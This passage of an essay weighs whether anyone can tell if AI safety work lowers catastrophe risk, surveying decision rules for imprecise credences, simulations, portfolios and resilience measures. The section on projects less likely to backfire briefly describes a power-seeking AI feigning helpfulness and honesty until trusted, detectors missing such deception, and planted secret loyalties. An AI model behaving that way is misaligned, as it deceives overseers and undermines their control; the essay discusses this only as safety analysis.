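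This is a good answer to Ngo, but it means DiGiovanni has to show, for each choice, that the likely error is larger than the apparent advantage. Another questioner asked him whether people would still be clueless about building an AI safety movement if they had a well-tested theory of movements that try to shape powerful new technologies. DiGiovanni suspected they would, because accuracy about the next few years wouldn't carry over to the impartial good, but he found it hard to judge without knowing what such a theory would look like. He doesn't rule out a good enough theory in principle, but thinks it would have to capture a "ludicrously complex" set of factors.

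Some philosophers reverse the argument. Richard Chappell thinks some actions are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it. DiGiovanni replies that people can't directly see that an action has better consequences across all of space and time. He says they can only weigh the consequences, and he has argued that they can't do that well enough. His reply is more convincing for the value of the whole future than for many ordinary harms. Most people would be much surer that giving a terrorist a working nuclear weapon is dangerous than of any premise in a philosophical argument.

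### How low could the value of AI risk work be?

Greaves accepts that people may have imprecise credences, but she and MacAskill don't think this undermines the case for reducing AI risk. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that such work saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 under every probability distribution in any reasonable set. That standard sounds moderately demanding, since it amounts to one life per $100,000.

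The threshold of 0.001 lives saved per $100 is extremely low when future lives are counted. Greaves and MacAskill treat 10²⁴ future people as a conservative estimate. If extinction would prevent that many lives, $100 has to lower its probability by only 10⁻²⁷ to save 0.001 lives in expectation, and a billion dollars has to lower it by only 10⁻²⁰. Practically any probability distribution under which the work reduces extinction risk will therefore meet the threshold, while any under which it increases the risk will miss it by a huge margin. Greaves and MacAskill are thus in effect claiming that no reasonable distribution has AI risk work doing harm on balance.

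DiGiovanni thinks that people who expect these efforts to reduce existential risk greatly underestimate the potential for backfire. Their claim is hard to defend if it covers everything people do in the name of AI safety, given what happened after the early warnings about superintelligence. But a donor can choose among projects, so they need only one project for which no reasonable probability distribution shows a net increase in risk, and DiGiovanni's position requires that no such project exist.

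### Does the narrower question escape?

The normative and empirical premises are both about total consequences across the universe. Neither implies that people are clueless about the probability of an AI catastrophe. To reach that conclusion, DiGiovanni would need a separate empirical premise about the causes of catastrophe.

Rob Wiblin and Holden Karnofsky came close to this question on the 80,000 Hours podcast when they discussed how often AI safety work backfires. Wiblin said that odds of 51 to 49 in favor of the work helping sounded realistic over the next billion years, and kept his more confident 60 to 40 for how it will look in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky expected the odds to get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small number, as people learn more about the long run.

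Karnofsky gave two sorts of reason for this, and only the second applies to the risk of catastrophe. The first concerns which futures are better. He said that AI systems might turn out to be wiser or kinder than people, so that keeping them under human control would be a mistake, and that a human dictator might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately. The second concerns whether safety work prevents a takeover at all. He worried that it could give false reassurance, or that exciting research could displace a better approach. Narrowing the question to catastrophe removes only the first sort of doubt, which fits with his view that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for smaller goals.

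Both men gave a best guess rather than suspending judgment. A probability of 50+ε% still favors the view that the work helps, and if the possible benefits and harms are equally large, an ordinary Bayesian should act on it. DiGiovanni would take such a small ε as a sign that the direction of the effect depends on arbitrary choices. Odds of 60 to 40 are more robust, but they come from two people's overall impressions and don't account for the sizes of the benefits and harms.

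The philosopher Simon Friederich is more pessimistic about the narrower question. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025), he separates effects that depend on countless coincidences from effects that would occur under a wide range of circumstances. A donor's bednet might save a child who later becomes a brutal general, but Friederich thinks the donor can disregard this possibility because it depends on coincidences. Bednets could also make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide wherever people use enough of them. That effect could matter a great deal, but researchers can study it. The charity evaluator GiveWell has looked into resistance, damage to local markets, unequal treatment within communities and the loss of skilled workers to the charity, and judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.

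Efforts to reduce existential risk rarely allow this kind of check. Friederich's main example is research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The research might help protect people from climate change, or it might make governments less willing to cut emissions, even if it goes no further than a small trial. Cutting nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting because the other side would be less able to retaliate. Friederich also mentions the familiar worry that safety-minded AI developers could bring about advanced AI too early. He finds it surprisingly hard to think of any existential risk measure that avoids such problems.

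All of these are ways of raising the risk itself, so restricting the question to catastrophe doesn't answer Friederich. But his conclusion is weaker than DiGiovanni's. He allows that a person facing such a complicated situation might tentatively expect one action to be better, and he calls this "complex uncertainty". He also thinks that people can have good reasons to try to influence the long-term future. His examples show that serious projects can backfire, but they don't show that no reasonable estimate of their net effect is possible.

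DiGiovanni thinks unfamiliarity, rather than distance in time, makes consequences hard to judge. He therefore disagrees with the view, which readers might take from Wiblin and Friederich, that people can judge near-term effects but not distant ones. A solar eclipse in 2090 is easy to predict even though it is decades away. If superintelligence arrives in five years, an AI catastrophe could happen soon and still depend on mechanisms that nobody has seen before.

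He is right, so a short deadline can't solve the problem with the narrower question. But unfamiliarity varies between projects as well as between periods. Whether a company will fix a reported security flaw is a familiar question, much more so than whether two governments will slow down or speed up after hearing that superintelligence is close. A project that depends on what the governments do therefore has a much larger *u*.

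Asking only about catastrophe also removes some unknowns. DiGiovanni points out that "misaligned AI takes over" could mean a universe full of paperclips or one in which humans keep 1% of the reachable space. Those futures may differ enormously in value, but both count as catastrophes because humans are lastingly disempowered. If the question is the value of the whole future, a single new idea can also outweigh everything considered so far, as when someone who has counted only humans starts to count insects. The ways a project can change the probability of an AI catastrophe are more limited, and people can at least search for them.

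Known and unknown harms together could still exceed the benefits. This concern remains almost as strong as before for founding an AI company, pausing development, restricting chip exports or telling governments how powerful AI will be. These projects work mainly by changing what rivals and states do in response, their plausible harms are about as large as their plausible benefits, and we can't tell from the historical record which are larger. A reasonable person could think they raise the risk or lower it. The concern is much weaker for a measure such as fixing a flaw that would let someone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI model. The fix adds little to what the model can do, and a company that would have released the model anyway has little reason to take more risk because of it. Someone who says that the direction of the fix's effect is completely open should be able to describe how the harm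 could be as large as the benefit.

DiGiovanni also argues that even a measure like this can have an uncertain overall effect, because it can displace work whose effect is uncertain. Suppose a project lowers the risk by 0.1 points under every reasonable distribution, but the person who does it would otherwise have worked on something that could change the risk by anywhere from −0.3 to +0.3 points. Compared with what would have happened, her choice changes the risk by somewhere between −0.4 and +0.2 points. The problem disappears if the project uses people and money that would otherwise have gone to something with no bearing on AI risk. It is hardest to avoid for the field's most sought-after researchers, who would almost certainly have worked on AI risk in some other way.

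## How should someone choose who cannot tell whether an intervention helps?

A funder who can't tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do with her money. The unanimity rule gives her little help because it forbids an option only if some alternative does better under every probability distribution in her set. If the set is broad, the rule permits her to fund a campaign to pause AI development, fund a company racing ahead with it, or keep the money.

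Several people have proposed rules that would give her more guidance, and three of them won prizes in the essay competition of August 2026. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges gave $2,500 to Elliott Thornley and $1,500 each to Magnus Vinding and a writer who uses the name Impartial Partially. The judges saw some promise in these approaches, but none of the 76 entries significantly changed their minds. The panel included Clifton, DiGiovanni and Andreas Mogensen, who wrote *Maximal Cluelessness*, so the judges' reasons are more useful than their verdict.

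### Ruling out options that are never best

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) imagines a choice among three options. The first saves 100 lives if some claim is true and nobody if it is false. The second saves 100 lives if the claim is false and nobody if it is true. The third saves one life for certain. The person choosing knows so little about the claim that her probability for it ranges from below 1% to above 99%.

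Under the unanimity rule, saving one life for certain is incomparable with either bet, since each bet might have less than a 1% chance of succeeding. But if the claim has probability *p*, the bets save 100*p* and 100(1 − *p*) lives in expectation, and the larger of these is always at least 50. Saving one life is therefore never the best option, and Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose it.

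A coin makes the argument stronger. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, she saves

½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

lives in expectation at every value of *p*. Even the unanimity rule now forbids the certain life. Under mild mathematical conditions the result is general: if an option is best under none of the distributions, some random mixture of the available options beats it under all of them. Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, because nothing can beat that option under all of them. In practice, someone can ask what probability she would name if forced to, and do whatever is best at that probability. As Thornley notes, this is almost what an ordinary Bayesian does.

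It is hard to tell which real options the argument excludes, because a donor has to ask whether reflection could make a gift the best of all her options. Thornley first suggested a much easier test, which compares the gift with slightly smaller and larger ones. By that test, a $5 gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is never best, because nobody could conclude by reflection alone that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. Thornley conceded that the test fails after a commenter pointed out that an option can fail to beat its neighbours without being worse than anything.

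Clifton also objects that it is odd to require the person to prefer the coin toss, since once the coin has landed she will hold one of the bets, and she doesn't prefer either bet to the certain life. Thornley agrees that this requirement is somewhat implausible but thinks that denying it means giving up a principle that is harder to reject. Clifton's other objection is that being best under a single distribution is a very weak reason to choose an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another, where the best option is leaving to campaign for a pause.

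The argument is much weaker when the bets can do harm. Suppose one AI project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if a claim is true and raises it by 1 point if the claim is false. Another project does the reverse, and a modest project lowers the risk by 0.1 points either way. Tossing a coin between the two large projects now has an expected effect of zero, and the modest project is the best option whenever the probability of the claim is between 45% and 55%. Thornley's rule therefore permits all three projects. It forbids inaction, but so does the unanimity rule, because the modest project is always better than doing nothing.

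### Grading the comparison

Vinding wants to replace the unanimity rule with one that allows for degrees. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, imagines a group who will otherwise be tortured for life, and an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. The unanimity rule doesn't favour that action over doing nothing. Vinding would ask how strongly the evidence favours it. If the expected benefit ranges from *a*, which is below zero, to *b*, which is above zero, one simple measure is

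(*a* + *b*) ÷ (*b* − *a*).

This is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width. It is close to 1 if nearly the whole range is above zero, as in the torture case, and 0 if the range is centered on zero.

In the earlier example of a pause in AI development, the expected effect ranged from 0.6 points more risk to 1.2 points less. That gives the pause a score of 0.6 ÷ 1.8 = 0.33. The 6,000 new signatures on the open letter, which made no difference under the unanimity rule, raise the score to 0.38. DiGiovanni's range for the effect of AI control research on takeover risk, from 1 point more to 2 points less, also gives a score of 0.33.

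These scores depend entirely on the ends of the range, which are the numbers people are least sure of. The range for the pause came from supposing that it had a 35% to 80% chance of working. If the upper figure is 60%, the score falls to −0.2 and the pause fails the rule. Vinding accepts that the ends are vague but thinks this leaves the choice undecided only when the score is near zero. DiGiovanni replies that when he weighs an action's total consequences, he sees no reason to think that either end is further from zero than the other. His reply is weaker for some narrower questions. When a company fixes a security flaw in an AI model, for instance, there may be good reasons to think that the possible harm is smaller than the possible benefit.

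Clifton found a more technical problem. To compare two actions, Vinding's rule uses the difference between their midpoints, and that difference can change sign when the same unrelated event is added to both. Vinding gives an example with four distributions, in which higher numbers are better:

| Distribution | A | B | Unrelated event | A plus event | B plus event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
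| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint on its own, but B does once the event is included. Vinding suggests that this may be reasonable, because the event changes the range of total outcomes. That is hard to accept, because a funder's choice between two AI projects could then depend on how uncertain she is about asteroids. Clifton prefers to take the midpoint of the *differences* between the options, so that the event cancels out. The differences here are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which favour neither option. But Clifton's version can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

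### Setting aside unclear effects

Another approach is to ignore the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach, called bracketing, using Mogensen's choice between a malaria charity and the Make-A-Wish Foundation. In the example, the malaria donation is worth 10 to the child it saves, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations get −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. The donor thinks the chance of resources running out is 30% if she pays for the wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if she gives to the malaria charity, because of its effects on population.

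The wish then has a total expected value of 6, while the malaria donation's ranges from −60 to 15, so the unanimity rule doesn't rank either option above the other. With bracketing, the donor sets future generations aside because it is unclear which option is better for them. She compares the remaining values, 10 for the malaria donation and 1 for the wish, and gives to the malaria charity.

It matters whether she sets people aside one by one or in groups. Suppose that A and B affect only Ann, Bob and Carol, and nobody has any idea whether some claim is true:

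| Option | Ann, Bob and Carol get, if the claim is true | Ann, Bob and Carol get, if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Ann does better under A. Bob and Carol might do better under either option, so under "bottom-up" bracketing we set them aside and choose A. But B produces 20 units of welfare in total and A only 11, whether or not the claim is true. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer "top-down" bracketing, which relies on the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Here, that group is all three people, and B is better for them as a group.

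*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends choosing A. It argues that reasons to help people come from the people themselves, and that Ann could complain about B, while neither Bob nor Carol has a clear complaint about A. Mogensen replied that who has a clear complaint depends on how we identify people. If we call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy", then A is certainly worse for Twiggy.

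Both kinds of bracketing can rank options in a circle, so a person might trade one option for another until she ends up with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by applying bracketing to whole sequences of choices.

Bracketing doesn't justify choosing an AI project whose effect on risk is unclear. A catastrophe would harm practically everyone alive. If a funder can't tell whether a pause makes one more likely, they can't tell whether the pause is better or worse for practically anyone, so bottom-up bracketing sets all those people aside. Only smaller and more certain effects remain, and an ordinary charity will usually do better on those. Kollin and colleagues themselves conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future. In a discussion of Clifton's *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025),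 one contributor doubted that AI risk work would be more cost-effective under bracketing than the best work on animal welfare.

Bracketing is more useful to someone who knows that her project lowers the risk but doesn't know whether humanity's survival would make the far future better. She can set the far future aside and lower the risk for the sake of people alive now.

### Acting on a best guess

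Michael Dickens, whose essay Aldred and Tremlett include in the judges' shortlist, thinks people should follow a simpler rule and act as if they had precise probabilities, even if they never write them down. He points out that mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it, so a judgment can rest on good reasons that nobody can yet state.

Dickens also interprets the open letter differently. If his view of a pause keeps changing as he thinks about it, that is because each new thought moves his estimate further than 6,000 signatures would. He still has an estimate at every moment. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, similarly treats a person's estimates as the running results of an unfinished calculation. Hearing a new argument is like receiving the result of a step the person hadn't done.

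The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a funder never learns which projects prevented a catastrophe, while mathematicians eventually learn which conjectures were true. A funder who follows the advice will at some point stop thinking and act on her current estimate of the chance that the project helps. If that estimate swings between 45% and 55% depending on what she read last, the value she stops at is close to random. Acting on it is no worse than any other way of choosing if she has nothing else to go on, but it doesn't justify saying that the project lowers the risk.

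*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) considers the more pragmatic argument that people may as well assume the unawareness argument is wrong, because if it is right, they have no good reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni replies that they could lose something by assuming this, because considerations such as honesty might otherwise have decided the matter.

### Money pumps and deference

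A classic argument against incomparability is that it can cost people money. Suppose a funder has put $1 million into a pause campaign, and considers the campaign incomparable with a research project on AI control. If someone offers to swap the campaign for the research project, she is free to accept. Suppose she does, and someone then offers to swap the research project for the same campaign with only $900,000. If she considers the smaller campaign incomparable with the research project too, she is free to accept again. She would then have the same campaign she started with, but with $100,000 less in it.

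This sequence of trades is a money pump. But incomparability only allowed her to make the swaps; it didn't require them. She can protect herself by refusing any option that is clearly worse than one she gave up earlier. Her choice then depends on her past choices, as with Elga's pair of bets, but she loses nothing by it. A precise ranking would also protect her, but any precise ranking would do, so the money pump gives her no reason to prefer one project to the other.

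Deference provides a different argument against the claim that no action is ever better than another. Suppose an adviser shares the funder's aims, has considered everything the funder has and much more, and has justifiably concluded that the campaign is better. It would be strange for the funder to think that following this advice is no better than doing the opposite. If the funder is right to follow it, the claim has at least one exception.

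DiGiovanni can accept such an exception in principle, but the argument doesn't help with present decisions about AI. No adviser has that kind of knowledge, and well-informed people disagree about whether pauses and chip controls lower the risk. When equally trustworthy advisers disagree, the funder still can't tell whether an intervention helps.

### What simulated altruists learned

Perhaps people can become less clueless by acting and seeing what happens. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tests this with simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 designed the simulations and wrote the essay, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

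In the main simulation, an altruist chooses 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. The interventions' true values come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so about half of them do harm. After trying one, the altruist gets a noisy measurement of its value. The essay compares four kinds of altruist over 300 runs:

| Altruist | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Has precise probabilities | 661 |
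| Has imprecise credences and picks at random from the options the unanimity rule permits | 670 |
| Always picks an intervention at random | About 0 |
| Has imprecise credences and acts only if an intervention beats the safe option under every distribution | 0 |

The difference between 661 and 670 is noise. The most cautious altruist never acted in any run, so it never learned anything that would have justified acting. The altruist who picked among permitted options started with 11 of them and ended with one, because each attempt produced information.

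This is a good argument against treating doubt as a reason for inaction, but DiGiovanni objected that he had never recommended inaction. The result also depends on feedback about the outcome that matters, which nobody gets about AI catastrophes, as the essay concedes. In another simulation, the altruist made a single choice with no feedback, and acting on a precise best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

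The essay's last model tries to do without such feedback. An altruist can stay in a familiar field, which is worth 1 unit per period, or enter an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar field turns out to be favourable, it is worth 2 units per period. If it is harmful, she loses 50 units once and goes back. Let *p* be the probability that it is favourable and *T* the number of periods. Exploring breaks even when

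*p* × *T* = (1 − *p*) × 51,

where 51 is the loss of 50 plus the unit she would have earned in the familiar field. With ten periods, *p* has to be at least 84%, but with 500 periods it only has to be 9%. So someone with 500 periods who thinks that *p* could be anything from 15% to 90% should explore, even under the unanimity rule.

The model nearly assumes its conclusion. It assumes that the altruist learns everything she needs to know about the field from one visit, that she knows how long she has, and that the harm has a limit. DiGiovanni objected that discovering *some* new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that determine whether an action helps. He also pointed out that nobody knows *T*.

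The limit on harm matters most for existential risk. Suppose that entering a harmful field ended everything instead of causing a loss of 50 units. The altruist would risk losing all *T* units she could have gained in the familiar field for a chance to gain *T* more. Exploring would break even at a 50% probability of success however long she had, and someone whose estimates ranged from 15% to 90% would again be unable to decide. The simulation supports trial and error where people survive their errors, as when researchers test a safety method on a small model, but not experiments that could themselves cause a catastrophe.

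### Funding many projects

Spreading money across many projects might also help, as Wiblin and Karnofsky argued for safety work as a whole. Suppose that *n* projects have independent effects of size 1 that add up, and that each project is 51% likely to lower the risk and otherwise raises it. The total reduction in risk then averages 0.02*n*, with a standard deviation of about √*n*. The probability that the projects lower the risk overall is roughly Φ(0.02√*n*), if half of any ties are counted as reductions.

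That works out at 58% for 100 projects and 98% for 10,000. But if every pair of projects has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation is about √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*). For large *n* this is close to *n*√*ρ*, which grows as fast as the average does. The probability can then never rise much above Φ(0.02 ÷ √*ρ*):

| Number of projects | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
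| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 58% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 58% | 53% |

The correlation between projects' outcomes would be only 0.01 if the share of projects that help were uncertain, with an average of 51% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Part of that uncertainty could be that safety work in general might speed up AI slightly more than people think, and funding more of it wouldn't average out that mistake.

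AI safety projects probably have more in common than this, because they rely on the same few funders and on similar assumptions about how companies behave. Shared mistakes therefore matter more than the number of projects. Wiblin and Karnofsky's conclusion is more likely to hold if the odds that each project helps are 60 to 40. A very large portfolio would then have a 98% chance of lowering the risk if the correlation between projects is 0.01, and a 74% chance if it is 0.1.

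A funder can do better still by combining projects that would backfire in opposite circumstances. Thornley credits Michael St. Jules with showing that a portfolio can beat doing nothing on every view of the world, even if no single project does. Suppose the funder doesn't know whether a shortage of chips or fear of accidents is holding AI developers back. Technical safety research lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points if it's the shortage, but raises it by 0.1 points if it's fear, because developers respond by building something more powerful. Publicising the failures of AI models lowers the risk by 0.3 points if it's fear, but raises it by 0.1 points if it's the shortage, because the publicity attracts investors. Funding both projects lowers the risk by 0.2 points in either case. The funder has to know when each project would backfire, but not which situation she is in.

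### Projects that are less likely to backfire

An obvious choice is research that does little to advance AI capabilities. McAleese roughly estimates that a project that directly lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points does more harm than good if it brings superintelligence forward by four days. On that estimate, few methods that also make AI much easier to sell would be worth choosing.

Some of the 39 projects Karnofsky listed for 80,000 Hours add little to what AI can do. Examples are training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, and developing ways to stop people from planting secret loyalties in a model. He is also keen on classifiers that block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Classifiers carry more risk of spillover, because a company with a good one can release a model that it might otherwise have had to hold back.

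Work with little spillover can still give false reassurance. Karnofsky suggested that an AI system seeking power might do best by being completely helpful and honest until people put it in charge of nearly everything. If a detector found nothing wrong with such a system and the system's developer relied on the result, the detector would do harm. Researchers can reduce this danger by reporting how often their detector misses models they have trained to deceive.

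Another possible approach is to build resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They favour measures that would help under many forecasts, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks, because people disagree so much about how AI will develop. They are wary of policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies could do serious harm if the forecast behind them is wrong.

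Resilience measures may help under every forecast, though very little under the worst one. Better-protected hospital computers, for example, won't matter much if a superintelligence takes over. Karnofsky gives a reason to think some defences would still be valuable. If people can make a takeover very hard while AI systems are at roughly human level, they can get useful work out of those systems. He thinks even a few months of this could yield millions of person-years of research.

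Resilience can also encourage people to take more risks, and by preventing small disasters it can remove the warnings that might have made them stop. This is the doomed climber's problem on the scale of a society. Incident reporting has this problem less than most defences, because it makes small failures more visible instead of only limiting the damage.

### Learning more and keeping options open

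Vinding thinks the best-supported strategies are researching which interventions help and building up flexible resources, mainly money and capable people. He points out that when a consideration reverses a verdict, it usually concerns a specific large intervention. Such considerations have less often counted against learning more, which also prepares people better for the next one.

The value of such research can be estimated in a simple case. Suppose a project is equally likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points or to raise it by 0.1, so funding it today has an expected effect of zero. Research could tell the funder which it will do, and would be right 60% of the time. If she funds the project only when the research favours it, which will happen half the time, she lowers the risk by 0.02 points on average in those cases and by 0.01 points overall. But she has to know that the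 research is better than chance, and the evidence on human judgment gives her little reason to think so when the questions are about superintelligence.

Learning can also leave someone with imprecise credences less sure than before. Suppose she has tossed a fair coin without looking at it, and has no idea whether an AI company will keep a promise. A friend who knows both outcomes truthfully tells her that the coin landed heads if and only if the company will keep its promise. Her probability of heads was 50%, but it now ranges from 0% to 100%, like her probability that the company will keep its promise. Hearing that the coin landed heads if and only if the company will break its promise would have had the same effect. So she could know in advance that listening to her friend would make her less certain about the coin.

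DiGiovanni thinks the side effects of any plan to build up knowledge or resources are too large and too poorly understood to ignore. He argued that even private reflection can backfire, because it changes which strategies come to mind later and might lead someone to attempt a worse one. In Tremlett's discussion thread *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), K. Kirdan accepted that learning can go wrong in special cases like this one but found it hard to believe that learning is generally no better than acting at random.

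His argument is more convincing when applied to publishing than to reflecting. Early writers on superintelligence influenced the founders of AI companies by sharing their ideas. A funder who spends a month studying export controls and publishes nothing has far fewer ways to make a catastrophe more likely. The main danger is that she becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

Saving money also gives her time to learn, but the money may become useless before she spends it. If there is a 20% chance each year that a catastrophe or a lasting solution will arrive first, the money has to become 25% more effective each year for waiting to break even. A commenter on Vinding's essay suggested that this is possible for some projects, because AI now lets small teams write software that once required large teams. But a chance to influence a law or a company's first safety policy may come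 only once. Savings can also do harm, for example if she invests them in the companies whose race worries her.

Keeping options open is safest when whoever holds the option wants to use it well, which is why Karnofsky is wary of giving governments the option to act on AI. Suppose a law allows a government to take control of the country's largest data centres. Using this power well would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and using it to entrench a dictator would raise the risk by two. The law then lowers the risk only if a government that used the power would use it well more than two-thirds of the time. The chance that the government uses the power at all affects how much the law changes the risk, but not whether the law raises or lowers it.

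Legislators can improve those odds by requiring a court's approval or giving the power an expiry date. But the power can change behaviour even if nobody uses it. Companies might hurry to finish a dangerous system before the government steps in, or move it to another country.

### Honesty and other moral reasons

When the consequences don't settle a choice, other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still can. In the discussion thread, Vasco Grilo asked DiGiovanni to compare two options: killing 100 people whose research could reduce uncertainty about how to do good, or giving them $10 million that someone would otherwise spend on torture. DiGiovanni agreed that people should prefer the grant, all things considered, but not on the grounds that they can tell its total consequences are better.

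Moral reasons of this kind apply to people who work on AI. A researcher who finds that a model deceives its users shouldn't hide the result, and a company shouldn't promise to pause if it doesn't intend to. Honesty can backfire too, as the early warnings about superintelligence may have, but the reason to be honest doesn't depend entirely on the outcome.

These reasons help much less with choosing a cause. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who could either work on preventing AI misalignment or study a branch of philosophy that makes no difference to anyone's welfare. Neither choice has to be dishonest or cruel. He thinks the work on AI looks clearly better only if its consequences are better, which she can't establish. Compassion might move her to help someone, but it is likely to draw her towards a hospital or a malaria charity, where she can see that she is helping.

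Moral reasons may be more useful for deciding *how* to work on AI risk. Many people think it is wrong in itself to join a company that is racing to build dangerous AI, even in the hope of making the company safer. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he understands this as a rule, like the one against littering, that people shouldn't do what would be harmful if everyone like them did it. He accepts the rule but thinks it doesn't apply here, because many of the other companies would keep racing without him. He compares his position to being in the wilderness and fighting tigers that are trying to kill him.

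The comparison works only if the fighting doesn't endanger anyone else. A company that builds a dangerous AI system exposes everyone to the risk, including people who never agreed to it. Someone who believes it is wrong to impose such a risk on others has a reason not to help build the system, even if she can't tell whether refusing would make a catastrophe more or less likely. She could still work on safety at a university, in government or for an independent evaluator.
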